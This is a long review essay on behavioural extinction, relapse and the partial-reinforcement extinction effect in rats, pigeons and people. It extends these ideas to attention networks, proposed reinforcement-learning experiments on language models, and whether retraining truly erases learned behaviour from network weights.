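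The rats that went through extinction in the second box pressed more than ten times as often when they returned to the first. Those that stayed in the first box for extinction pressed 67% more when they moved to the second. All 32 rats pressed more outside the box where extinction had taken place. The 67% rise is smaller but is stronger evidence for suppression, because moving to a different box after training reduced pressing in this experiment. The rise must therefore have come from leaving the place of extinction.

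Bouton and colleagues also found that this kind of renewal was about as strong after 12 sessions of extinction as after four. In another experiment, they put rats back in the training box for long periods without the lever, to weaken any expectation of food there. All of those rats still pressed more in the training box than in the extinction box. Bouton also describes rats that had pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. After 20 sessions of extinction elsewhere, they pressed about as often back in the training box as they had at the start of extinction.

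Leaving the place of extinction doesn't always revive a response. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020), 12 rats trained and extinguished in one box responded less in a different one. Renewal alone also doesn't show how closely the returning habit matches the old one. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026), rats had a row of levers. When only the middle lever had earned food, returning to the training box after extinction briefly restored the pressing and its old distribution across the row. When any lever had worked, each rat developed its own distribution, which returned less closely after extinction. These individual preferences are more like superstitions, because the choice of lever had not affected the reward.

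Rapid reacquisition, a form of savings, is less dependable than renewal. Bouton cites an experiment in which rabbits learned to blink at a signal, lost the response in extinction, and then relearned it faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. But after many extinction trials, relearning a fear can be slower than learning it the first time, even when other tests show that the original fear survives. Moving the animal to another box speeds up relearning. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence of erasure, since the animal may still be recalling the extinction.

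In a resurgence experiment, a rat first earns food by pressing a lever. The experimenter then stops rewarding presses and rewards another action, such as pulling a chain. When pulling the chain stops earning food too, the rat goes back to pressing the lever, although that still earns nothing. Bouton and colleagues suggest that this is a form of renewal. In their account, the rat learned that the lever was useless during the phase when pulling the chain earned food, and the end of that food puts it in a new situation. *Context change explains resurgence* defends the same idea.

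If all these effects come from a failure to recall extinction, a reminder of extinction should reduce them. In experiments Bouton describes, a brief cue that had appeared occasionally during extinction reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal when it was presented again just before the test. But the effects don't all depend on the same parts of the brain, so "context" may cover several mechanisms. According to *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, damage to the hippocampus can abolish renewal but not reinstatement, while damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to it, can abolish reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery.

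### Why a single number is not enough

In its one-signal form, the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce any of these returns. Once V has fallen to zero, neither a month's wait nor a new box changes it. Neither does a shock without a tone, because the rule updates only signals that are present. When the pairings resume, V rises from zero exactly as it did the first time, because a V of zero is the same whether or not it was once high. Gershman and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning models have the same problem.

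The full rule does better, because it computes the prediction error from the combined strength of everything present, including the box. Suppose a tone with a strength of 1 goes through extinction in a new box with a strength of 0. If both change at the same rate, they stop when the tone reaches 0.5 and the box reaches −0.5, because their sum is then zero. In any other neutral box, the tone would again produce an expectation of 0.5, so extinction would have erased half of the original learning and covered the other half.

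*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) adds the assumption that the box's negative strength fades with time, which produces spontaneous recovery as well. It predicts less of this recovery if the test takes place in a different box from extinction, but apparently nobody had done that experiment. There is already evidence against the basic idea, because a box with a strength of −0.5 should also reduce fear of other signals, and Bouton and colleagues cite several experiments that failed to find this effect in the extinction box. They think it is more likely that the animal uses the box to determine which meaning of the tone applies. This is consistent with an instrumental experiment they cite, in which Rescorla extinguished one action in the presence of a light and another in the presence of a noise. Each action was weakest with the stimulus that had accompanied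 its own extinction.

### Deciding whether the situation has changed

Bouton's account doesn't specify when an animal treats an experience as belonging to a new context. *The computational nature of memory modification* proposes that an animal infers hidden situations, called latent causes, because it can't observe why tones and shocks go together. In this model, the animal learns a separate associative strength for each situation, so extinction weakens the original memory only to the extent that the animal believes the original situation still holds.

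A prediction error then gives the animal reason both to revise its expectation and to think that the situation has changed. A small error leaves little to revise, and a large one protects the old memory by suggesting that the situation is new. Errors of intermediate size should therefore change the old memory most.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. A rat expects a shock after 90% of tones in the old situation and after 5% in a new one. Before the next tone, it considers the old situation ten times as likely. A tone without a shock has a probability of 0.10 in the old situation and 0.95 in the new one, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the old situation become

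10 × 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

or about even. If the situation stays the same and the rat has not yet revised its expectations, a second tone without a shock changes the odds to

10 × 0.10² / 0.95² ≈ 0.11

or 9 to 1 in favour of a new situation. From then on, the rat learns mainly that the new situation is safe, and its memory of the old one stays dangerous.

Suppose instead that shocks had gradually become rarer, until the rat expected one after only half of the tones. After two tones without a shock, the odds would still favour the old situation by 10 × 0.50² / 0.95² ≈ 2.8 to 1, so the rat would mostly keep revising its original memory.

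The model explains spontaneous recovery by weighting each past trial by one divided by the time since it. If conditioning takes place on Monday and extinction on Tuesday, with the same number of trials, their weights on Wednesday are 1/2 and 1, so the safe situation is twice as likely as the dangerous one. Thirty days after extinction, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, so the two are almost equally likely. A rat that expects a shock 90% of the time in the dangerous situation and never in the safe one would put the chance of a shock at 30% on Wednesday and 44% a month later. These figures ignore the possibility of a third situation. Because conditioning is always older than extinction, its weight is always lower, and the model predicts that recovery is never complete. A few experiments have found apparently complete recovery, which this version can't explain.

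### Making the change gradual

Gershman and colleagues designed their 2013 experiments to keep rats from inferring a new situation. One group received standard extinction. A second group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 of the 24, so the shocks became less frequent. A third received the same number of shocks in roughly the reverse pattern, with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. All the rats heard the last nine tones without shocks. The table shows the percentage of the tone that the rats spent freezing in two separate experiments.

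| Type of extinction | First experiment, end of extinction | 30 days later | Second experiment, end of extinction | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

Fear returned less after gradual extinction in both tests. The reverse group's results show that a few shocks during extinction are not enough to reduce this return, and that their order matters. But the day after extinction, rats in the gradual and reverse groups froze more than those in the standard group. In a correction, *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) added that freezing in these two groups had risen since the end of extinction.

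The result also supports latent-cause models less strongly than it seems to. According to Song and colleagues, the original model does not predict the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. Their own version does, but only with extra assumptions, for example that rats give more weight to recent trials and settle on one interpretation between sessions. They chose these assumptions to fit the existing results, and their model still fails to predict the overall rise in fear in the reverse group.

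Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. After conditioning with 0.8-milliamp shocks, rats in the gradual groups received shocks of 0.4 milliamps on the first day, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the third, followed by tones alone. Their fear returned less than after standard extinction. Giving the same shocks in a scrambled order, or going straight to the weakest shock, did not reduce the return of fear. Each group had about eight rats, and the results were somewhat uneven. Three of the experiments tested both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement in rats that began extinction soon after conditioning in the same box. Gradual extinction had a statistically reliable advantage only in reinstatement in two of these experiments, and only in spontaneous recovery in the third.

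In the most informative experiments, conditioning took place in a different box from extinction, or three weeks before it. Under these conditions, gradual extinction led to more spontaneous recovery than standard extinction did. This makes sense if the rats already regarded the situation as new, because the weak shocks would then have taught them that the new situation was dangerous too. The result contradicts the latent-cause model that Kennedy and colleagues set out to test, in which a change of box or a delay doesn't itself create a new memory, but it fits other latent-cause models in which it can.

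Evidence from people is mixed. Song and colleagues cite a successful replication, but *The effect of gradual extinction training* (2024) was inconclusive because volunteers in the gradual group still reacted fearfully to the signal at the end of extinction, which made a lasting benefit hard to measure.

In a related method, Bouton's laboratory paired a signal with food on one in eight extinction trials. The animals' responses fell less than in ordinary extinction, but they later relearned more slowly. Bouton's explanation is that an occasional reward had become part of extinction, so it no longer signalled that the old conditions were back. Intermittent reward during the original training instead makes the behaviour last longer once reward stops.

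At least one successful method seems to use larger errors, not smaller ones. In *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, 12 rats had learned to press a lever for sugar during several signals. After some ordinary extinction, the researchers paired one signal with another, which made the rats press more, and kept presenting a third signal alone. A week later, pressing recovered less during the signal from the pair than during the third signal. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, two signals together create a larger expectation and therefore a larger correction when no sugar comes. A latent-cause model could explain this result if the error was still too small to indicate a new situation, but modelers would need to specify the threshold in advance.

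### Reminders, spacing and several settings

Two influential studies, one with rats and one with people, reported that a single reminder could make extinction last. A day after being conditioned to fear a signal paired with shock, the subjects received the signal once without the shock. Extinction began between ten minutes and an hour later, and fear did not return in tests of renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery. In people, the benefit was still present after a year. Waiting six hours before extinction eliminated the benefit. The reminder was itself an extinction trial, so the only obvious difference from ordinary extinction was the longer gap after that first trial.

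*The computational nature of memory modification* explains why a gap before extinction helps by supposing that the animal repeatedly reconsiders the missing shock. In the first round, it slightly lowers its old expectation of a shock. The missing shock then seems less surprising in the old situation, so the animal finds it more plausible that the old situation still holds and lowers the expectation further. If extinction starts immediately, there is no time for this, and if it starts much later, the delay itself suggests a new situation. The model allows up to three rounds, the number that best fit existing data. A better test than that fit would be the model's prediction that distracting the animal during the gap removes the benefit.

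Several laboratories have replicated the reminder effect, but at least four studies found no lasting reduction in fear. One used a memory that was 29 days old instead of one day old, and another carried out conditioning and extinction in different rooms. The model can reproduce both failures. Neither study varied the factor that might explain its failure, but a later comparison found that newer memories were easier to change. Age doesn't seem to explain the failure in *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* (2020), which tested 40 people in virtual reality. They underwent extinction on day two, and on day three their startle responses recovered equally whether or not they had received a reminder.

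A reminder before extinction may not be enough to keep older fear memories from returning. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* (2020) studied mice with month-old fear memories. Those that spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open arena two hours before the reminder and extinction showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement.

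The spacing of trials also seems to affect which memory is open to change. In one experiment, rats heard a feared tone twice without a shock, then received a drug that can disrupt a recently recalled memory by blocking protein production. When the tones were an hour apart, the drug did not reduce the fear. As the gap grew to six hours, a day and a week, the rats showed steadily less fear when tested later. In the latent-cause model, two tones close together suggest a new, safe situation, so the drug disrupts the memory of safety. With a long gap, the second tone is more likely to recall the original fear. This is only indirect evidence about spaced extinction, because the procedure included a drug and longer gaps also meant more time between conditioning and the final test.

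Bouton and colleagues cite a 2006 study from the same laboratory, which found that extinction in several settings does not necessarily make relapse less likely. One might expect it to help, because a new place would then be more likely to resemble one where the animal had learned that the signal was safe.

Even when an animal shows no fear in any test, the memory may still exist, and researchers may not have found the conditions that revive it. In one study, blocking protein production after a reminder reduced rats' fear a day later, but the fear was back after six days. In another, rats given a protein-blocking drug soon after conditioning later seemed to have forgotten their fear, but a second dose just before the test brought it back. A return of the old behaviour proves that some of the learning survived.

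### When the reward never depended on the habit

Ending a reward is an awkward way to extinguish a superstition, because the reward never depended on the behavior. Suppose food normally comes in half of the short intervals in a session. The table compares an ordinary habit and a superstition under three ways of trying to eliminate them.

| | Chance of food with the habit | Chance of food without it | Contingency |
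|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary habit during training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Superstition during training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Food ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free food | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Food only for not responding | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Ending the food lowers the contingency between an ordinary habit and food from 0.5 to 0, but for a superstition the contingency is 0 even while food is coming. A pigeon that turns in circles can learn that food has stopped, but it gets no evidence that food would come just as often if it stood still. Restarting the food restores the conditions in which the bird used to turn, so Bouton's account would predict a relapse. Skinner's hopping pigeon did resume its hop the first time he restarted the clock that delivered the food.

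Free food also lowers the contingency of an ordinary habit to 0, but without removing the food. An animal that has stopped responding while still receiving free food should be less likely to relapse at the next free meal, because it received food during both training and extinction, so food no longer distinguishes the two. For a superstition, though, free food continues the original training, including the accidental pairings of response and food.

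Rewarding an animal for not responding gives it a reason to stop. If a bird gets food for standing still but not for turning, the contingency is negative, and the bird misses food by turning. A negative contingency reduced the behaviour at the hopper wall in most of the pigeons that Timberlake and Lucas tested.

But this treatment, too, may suppress the habit rather than erase it. Bouton describes rats that learned to associate a tone first with shock and then with food. Their fear declined but returned after they received shocks alone. Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, predict from simulations that pairing a feared signal with reward should prevent relapse better than extinction does, in new places and after a delay. Their prediction concerns signals and may not apply to actions. The old action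 may also resurge once the reward for the alternative ends.

If a pigeon began turning in circles again when free food resumed after this treatment, the cause would be as unclear as it was when Skinner restarted his clock. An experimenter would need to test whether the treated bird took up the movement sooner or more often than similar birds that had never turned in circles.

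## Why habits rewarded only sometimes are slower to extinguish

A behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after rewards stop than one that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. It matters for superstition because coincidental rewards rarely follow every instance of a behaviour. Skinner's pigeon hopped more than 10,000 times after its feedings stopped, but Skinner had no comparison bird that was fed after every hop, so we can't tell how much of that persistence came from partial reward.

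### Pecking at a light that no longer brings food

Gibbon, Farrell and colleagues (1980), in *Partial reinforcement in autoshaping with pigeons*, trained 25 groups of pigeons, most with four birds each. A key lit up green for ten seconds, and food then followed with a probability of 10%, 33%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the group. Pecking did not affect whether food came, but the birds began to peck the lit key anyway, as pigeons often do when a light predicts food.

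The birds pecked regularly for about 15 sessions, with 25 feedings in each, and then got no food for ten sessions. Each of these ten sessions lasted as long as 25 feedings would have taken under the old schedule. Birds trained at 100% therefore saw 250 lights without food, while birds trained at 10% saw about 2,500.

Gibbon and colleagues measured each bird's pecking as a share of its rate at the end of training. Over the first 250 lights without food, birds trained with a lower probability of food kept up more of their pecking. When the gaps between lights were short, persistence increased steadily as that probability fell. With the two longest gaps, mainly the groups trained at 10% were more persistent than the others.

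The effect disappeared when the researchers compared the groups session by session. Over 250 lights without food, a bird trained at 100% missed 250 feedings it had reason to expect, but a bird trained at 10% missed only about 25. Pecking declined at about the same speed per missed feeding in every group. This doesn't prove that missed feedings caused the decline, because every session contained the same number of them, so the number of sessions would have predicted the decline equally well.

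Children show the effect too. In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children learned a rule for the order of their responses. After continuous reward, correct responses fell from 75% in training to 51% in extinction. Children who received partial reward learned the rule less well, with 66% correct in training, but fell only to 59% in extinction.

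### Why a simple value learner predicts the opposite

Suppose a learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward a behaviour brings, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It gives up the behaviour when V falls below 0.1. When reward stops, its estimate after n misses is

V = V₀ × 0.9ⁿ

where V₀ is the estimate at the end of training. If the behaviour always earned a reward of 1, V₀ is close to 1 and the learner gives up after 22 misses. If it earned the reward 25% of the time, V₀ is around 0.25 and the learner gives up after nine. A lower threshold delays both but leaves the continuously rewarded habit about 13 misses ahead.

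The model still fails if we measure the decline relative to the starting level, as Gibbon and colleagues did with their pigeons. Both estimates lose 10% of their value with each miss, so the model predicts no difference.

The partially rewarded learner would also repeatedly come close to giving up, or actually give up, during training, because at a 25% reward rate any nine attempts in a row have a 7.5% chance of going unrewarded. Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, points out that animals instead respond steadily between unpredictable rewards, even when the rewards are far apart.

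Gallistel also objects that a missing reward isn't an event. When rewards come at unpredictable times, there is no particular moment when a reward fails to arrive, so the modeller has to choose one. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) does this by setting a waiting time after which its simulated network of neurons no longer predicts the outcome.

Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell write in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* that the effect also challenges many theories in which a stronger association makes a response more likely. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university textbook chapter, describes a related problem. After continuous reward, larger rewards lead to faster extinction, and several studies suggest that more training does too. A value learner would instead keep responding longer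 after larger rewards.

### Noticing that reward has stopped

An old explanation, which the textbook chapter credits to Mowrer and Jones, is that animals stop responding when they can tell extinction apart from training. Partial reward makes this harder because unrewarded responses were already common in training. If responses are rewarded 25% of the time, the chance of ten unrewarded responses in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, but if they are rewarded 90% of the time, it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion.

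How soon a learner should conclude that reward has stopped also depends on how likely it thought this was beforehand. If it gave this a 1% chance and was used to being rewarded 25% of the time, then after ten misses it should still put the odds at more than 5 to 1 that nothing has changed. With the same initial estimate, a learner used to being rewarded 90% of the time should put the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of a change after only three misses.

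The table shows the smallest number of misses in a row that would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring in training.

| Chance of reward in training | Misses needed | Expected rewards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 11 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 |

The number of misses rises steeply as reward becomes rarer, but the number of expected rewards missed soon levels off at about three. This is because, when the chance of reward p is small, the probability of n misses in a row is approximately e^(−np), where np is the number of rewards the learner would have expected. A learner that detects change this way would therefore behave much like Gibbon's pigeons.

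Gallistel and John Gibbon had earlier proposed that extinction depends on how many expected rewards the animal has missed. Gallistel's 2012 paper derives this from a fuller calculation, in which the animal estimates the chance of reward from experience and treats a change as more likely the longer it has been responding. The calculation predicts that the number of trials to extinction rises roughly in proportion to the number of trials per reward in training. This prediction only approximately matches the pigeon data, because the predicted curve bends slightly upwards and the pigeons' curve bends slightly downwards.

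But animals can persist long after they have apparently noticed the change. Gallistel describes an unpublished experiment in which a lever slid out near a food hopper ten seconds before each pellet. When the pellets stopped, the mice soon stopped poking their noses into the hopper but kept pressing the lever much longer. Partial reward prolonged both behaviours, but it prolonged pressing far more than poking. Gallistel suggests that pressing belongs to foraging, where it is useful to keep checking whether food has returned, while poking only collects food that is already there. If that is right, a superstitious movement could continue as a way of checking, even in an animal that no longer expects food.

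If partial reward leads an animal to treat training and extinction as one situation, because the change is hard to notice, Gershman and colleagues predict less spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. The habit might then be less likely to return, even though it takes longer to extinguish.

### Frustration and memory for misses

Two other explanations focus on what the animal learns during training. According to Amsel's frustration theory, an animal that expects food is frustrated when none comes. A partially rewarded animal feels this during training, keeps responding and is eventually rewarded, so it learns to respond while frustrated. A continuously rewarded animal first feels frustration during extinction, so it hasn't learned to keep responding. Capaldi's sequential theory is based on memory instead of frustration. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarizes the theory as saying that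 the animal associates a run of unrewarded responses with the reward that follows it.

The two theories are hard to separate when trials come close together. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, explains that a bird may then still have a trace of the previous trial in its short-term memory. A partially rewarded bird learns to respond after both rewarded and unrewarded trials, while a continuously rewarded bird learns to respond only after rewarded ones. Extinction therefore disrupts the continuously rewarded bird more, even without frustration. Birds also show the effect when trials are far apart, which fits Amsel's theory better unless their memory of the last outcome lasts that long.

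Changing the order of rewards while keeping their number constant is a better test of Capaldi's theory. Suppose two rats each receive four rewards in 16 trials a day. One is rewarded after every three unrewarded trials, and the other is rewarded on the first four trials and not on the other 12. Only the first rat regularly finds that unrewarded trials lead to reward, so Capaldi's theory predicts that it will persist longer. If persistence depended only on the number of expected rewards missed, there would be no difference, because both rats were rewarded 25% of the time. Order seems to matter in some way. *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (Jiao and Harris, 2024) reports that what animals learn about the sequence of trials can interfere with the effect.

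### Where the effect disappears or reverses

The effect is widespread but not universal. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* tried to reproduce it in mice that had learned to fear a signal and, to the researchers' surprise, found that partial reinforcement made no difference to extinction.

Reward rate may explain some of the disagreement. A 12-second signal that brings food half the time and a 24-second signal that always brings it both provide one reward per 24 seconds of signal. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* controlled the rate of reward in two experiments and found no evidence that partial reward slowed extinction in mice. This is expected if animals judge missed rewards by time, because the same time without food then means the same number of missed rewards. The paper also criticises an earlier study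 that did report slower extinction at matched rates. The continuously rewarded mice in that study responded more at the start of extinction and never fell below the partially rewarded ones, so their faster decline is hard to interpret.

The effect can reverse when the same animal experiences two schedules. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (Nevin and Grace, 2000) reviews research in which pigeons pecked under two alternating signals with different rates or amounts of food. Pecking persisted longer in extinction under the signal that had brought more food. In one experiment, rewards came about 60 times an hour under one signal and 20 under the other, and free food between the signals disrupted pecking less under the richer one. The reversal may occur partly because an animal with two schedules can notice that reward has stopped under the richer signal and apply this to the poorer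 one.

Nevin and Grace explain such results by analogy with physics. The rate of a behaviour is like the velocity of a moving body, and its resistance to disruption is like the body's mass, which increases with the rewards received in that setting. Extinction disrupts the behaviour in two ways. It breaks the link between response and reward, and it changes the situation by removing the rewards themselves, a change that is more noticeable if they were frequent. In symbols,

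log(B_x / B₀) = −x × (c + d × r) / rᵃ

where B₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, B_x is the rate after time x, and r is the number of rewards per hour in training. The constants c and d measure the two kinds of disruption, and a determines how quickly the mass grows with r.

With the values Nevin and Grace estimated (c = 1, d = 0.001 and a = 0.35), the speed of decline is 0.36 after 20 rewards an hour, 0.25 after 60 and 0.17 after 500. It then rises again, to 0.27 after 4,000, a rate that continuous reward can reach. Under the formula, more reward can make a habit last longer at the low rates used in the pigeon experiments, and continuous reward can make it end sooner. The fit is a weak test of the idea, though, because Nevin and Grace estimated four constants from only nine measurements, at two reward rates.

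Nevin and Grace's account has an awkward implication for superstition, because free rewards should add to a behaviour's mass even though they weaken the link between the behaviour and reward. They describe a study in which children earned points for relaxing their muscles in two situations. In one, the children also received points or toys regardless of what they did. When all rewards ended, the children kept relaxing for longer in that situation.

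Rewarding a better behaviour can have the same side effect. Nevin and Grace also describe a child with an intellectual disability who often stole food. Rewarding proper eating made the thefts much rarer, but when adults physically blocked them, the child kept trying far longer than before proper eating was rewarded. This is a single case, but it suggests that a treatment can make a habit less frequent and more persistent.

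### Tests in artificial agents

At least one reinforcement learning agent, built by Redish and colleagues and cited by Gershman and colleagues, shows the effect. It uses the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. Partial reward has already exposed it to long waits, so the start of extinction looks less like a new situation. This shows that the mechanism can produce the effect, but not that animals use it.

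Language models can also learn from outcomes in their prompt, without changing their weights. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues found that models learning this way adjust more after outcomes that are better than expected than after worse ones. In the value learner above, such an asymmetry slows extinction after both partial and continuous reward, but it doesn't produce the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. If the learner moves 20% of the way towards a reward but only 5% of the way towards a miss, being rewarded 25% of the time in training leaves its estimate at about 0.57 instead of 0.25. In extinction, it then stops responding after about 34 misses, compared with 45 if it was rewarded every time.

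Two other studies found language models persisting with old behaviour. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* reports that models kept giving previously successful answers after a slight change in the problem made those answers wrong. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, describe a similar insensitivity when ChatGPT follows a rule. To test for the partial-reinforcement effect, researchers would need to compare prompts in which an answer had always succeeded with prompts in which it had succeeded only sometimes. A model that reasons well from the record should persist longer after partial success, because a run of failures is much less surprising when the answer has sometimes failed before.

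Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, comes closer to the animal experiments. Qiao trained small networks to associate items within a sequence, then presented one item without its partner. In networks with softmax attention, the kind most language models use, the association largely disappeared but returned strongly when the original context came back. The tests cover extinction and renewal but not partial reward, and they concern temporary learning within a sequence, not changes to a model's weights.

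### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether partial reward makes a habit in a model's weights harder to remove. Researchers could run one using a calculation that can be laid out in two ways, A and B. They would train copies of a language model until 95% of answers used layout A. Half of the copies would be rewarded for every answer that used A, and the other half for a random 25% of those answers. Answers that used B would earn nothing.

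The researchers would then reward B and never A in all the copies, because under GRPO ending the reward would not change the habit. They would count how many answers it took for A to fall below 50%. Partially rewarded copies would probably need more updates to reach 95%, so some fully rewarded copies should receive extra training to match.

The most important variation is whether the model's prompt includes the rewards for its recent answers. In ordinary training it doesn't, so the model can't detect that rewards have stopped or keep track of a run of unrewarded answers. In both stages, half the copies in each group should have these rewards in their prompts.

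| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Simple value learner | Fully rewarded copies keep A longer |
| Noticing that reward has stopped | Partially rewarded copies keep A longer, but only if they can see their results |
| Expected rewards missed | As above, with about four times as many answers but equally many expected rewards missed |
| Capaldi's memory for misses | As above, but only if training showed rewards arriving after runs of misses |
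| Amsel's frustration | Partially rewarded copies keep A longer if something in the model acts like frustration |
| Behavioural momentum | Extra free rewards during training make A last longer |

The frustration account has no obvious counterpart in a language model, though a researcher could look for internal activity that occurs when an expected reward doesn't arrive, then test whether suppressing it makes the habit extinguish faster. The momentum account is also hard to apply to the main comparison, because its formula depends on the number of rewards per hour, a rate with no clear equivalent in training.

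If partially rewarded copies kept A longer even without seeing their results, the cause would have to be in the training updates. One possible cause is that, in GRPO, a group of answers that all use A produces no update under full reward, but under partial reward only some of those answers are rewarded, so the model keeps changing. In the coin-toss experiments, clipping seemed to turn such random differences in reward into a push towards whatever was already likely. Partial reward could therefore keep strengthening a habit after full reward had stopped doing so. Researchers could test this by training both the fully and partially rewarded copies well past the 95% mark, with and without clipping, before rewarding B.

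## Whether retraining removes a habit from a neural network

Several recent studies have tested whether a habit can return after training has removed it from a neural network. The answer depends partly on whether the network learned the habit from its prompt or in its weights. A prompt includes the conversation so far, so it still contains the original lesson alongside whatever came later. Weights don't store past lessons separately, because each update changes the same numbers, but enough of an old lesson may survive in them to bring the habit back.

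### Extinction inside a prompt

Qiao tested extinction and renewal in small networks with one or two attention layers. The training sequences contained 4 to 16 random cue-outcome pairs and never included extinction.

The networks differed in how they remember pairs. Softmax attention keeps every earlier token. When a cue comes up again, the network compares it with all the earlier tokens and averages their outcomes, giving closer matches more weight:

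response = Σ wᵢ × outcomeᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and grow exponentially with similarity. Other networks compress everything they have read into a single table of fixed size. One of these, DeltaNet, corrects its table after each pair in proportion to the prediction error, and Qiao proves that this correction is the Rescorla-Wagner rule in different notation. DeltaNet therefore extinguishes by unlearning, while softmax attention is closer to Bouton's account, in which both lessons remain.

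Suppose a cue appears eight times with an outcome of 1 in context X, then eight times with an outcome of 0 in context Y, and an earlier token counts three times as much if its context matches the present one. In Y, softmax attention gives a response of 8 / (8 + 24) = 0.25. Back in X, it gives 24 / (24 + 8) = 0.75. The network learns nothing between the two tests and only weights the same 16 tokens differently. By contrast, a DeltaNet table with a learning rate of 0.3 reaches 0.94 after the eight pairings and falls to 0.05 after the eight cues without the outcome. If the context has no associative strength of its own, the response stays at 0.05 back in X.

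The trained networks mostly behaved this way. With softmax attention, eight extinction trials removed 94.2% of the response. In a separate test of renewal, returning to the original context restored 38.8% of the response in one-layer networks and 43.8% in two-layer networks, excluding the separate effects of the cue and the context. Of 21 networks with error-correcting memories, 18 showed no renewal beyond those separate effects.

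The trained DeltaNet networks lost only 13.9% of their response in extinction, so they had little to regain in a renewal test. The three error-correcting networks that showed renewal were among those that had extinguished most. Pairing the cue with a new outcome is a better test of erasure. After five pairings with one outcome and five with another, DeltaNet kept 6.5% of the first association and softmax attention kept 67.6%. A simulation of DeltaNet's rule also showed almost no savings, with relearning after extinction only 1.06 times as fast as learning about a new cue.

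Qiao tested for spontaneous recovery by inserting unrelated pairs between extinction and the test. Two-layer DeltaNet networks at first seemed to recover 8.1% of the response. But some tests came later in the sequence than anything in training, and the networks tended to give the recent outcome for new cues. With controls for both problems, the largest average rise was 0.29%. There were exceptions. In one follow-up, blank tokens came after unusually strong extinction, and the response rose by 12.4% more than in a control.

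These networks are tiny, and Qiao did not test full-sized language models. Some of those now combine softmax layers with error-correcting ones, and Qiao expects that the softmax layers could still cause renewal. If large models behave like these small networks, a correction in the middle of a long conversation would compete with the earlier text instead of replacing it, and the old behaviour could return when the conversation goes back to its original topic.

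The correction also lasts only for the conversation. Suppose a user objects to the model saying "Good question" and the model drops the phrase for the rest of the chat. The next chat does not contain the objection, so a model whose weights favour the phrase will start using it again.

### Testing for old learning in the weights

An extinguished fear can return after a month in which nothing happens to the rat, but a network's weights do not change with time alone. A developer who stores a model for a year and then runs it on the same prompt with the same software will get essentially the same probabilities as before. If a habit came back after a year, something else must have changed, such as the date in the prompt, the system prompt, or the weights through further training.

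Networks are also easier to test than rats. Each test without food further extinguishes a rat's habit, whereas researchers can copy a network and run a different test on each copy. They can change the prompt to test for renewal, or give a copy more training to see how quickly the habit returns.

The usual measure of relearning is

savings = 1 − (steps the treated model needs / steps a naive model needs)

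where the naive model never had the habit but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the treated model needs 90 steps and the naive one 100, savings are 10%. If both need 90, the treated model relearned quickly only because the habit is easy to learn. Savings could arise because a habit has several parts. A model must recognise the occasion for "Good question" as well as produce the phrase, so breaking the connection between the two is enough to stop the habit, and relearning may only have to repair that connection.

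In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small network to complete an opening phrase with a secret, then edited the parts of the network responsible. In one version, editing less than 1% of the parameters cut the probability of the secret from almost 1 to about 0.0001. When they trained edited networks on the secret again, one type of edit was undone in a single step, with the probability back above 90%. But they did not test how quickly a network that had never learned the secret would learn it. They also recorded two steps for the unedited network, which already knew the secret and should have needed none, so a difference of one step means little. Training on other text of the same kind, without the secret, did not bring it back in 50 steps.

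*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used better controls. The researchers trained speech-recognition networks on one language, such as German, and then switched abruptly to another, such as French. After 4,000 updates on French, a network correctly predicted the next piece of a German sentence only 25.9% of the time, about as well as when scrambled input replaced the audio. When later retrained on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had previously learned only French.

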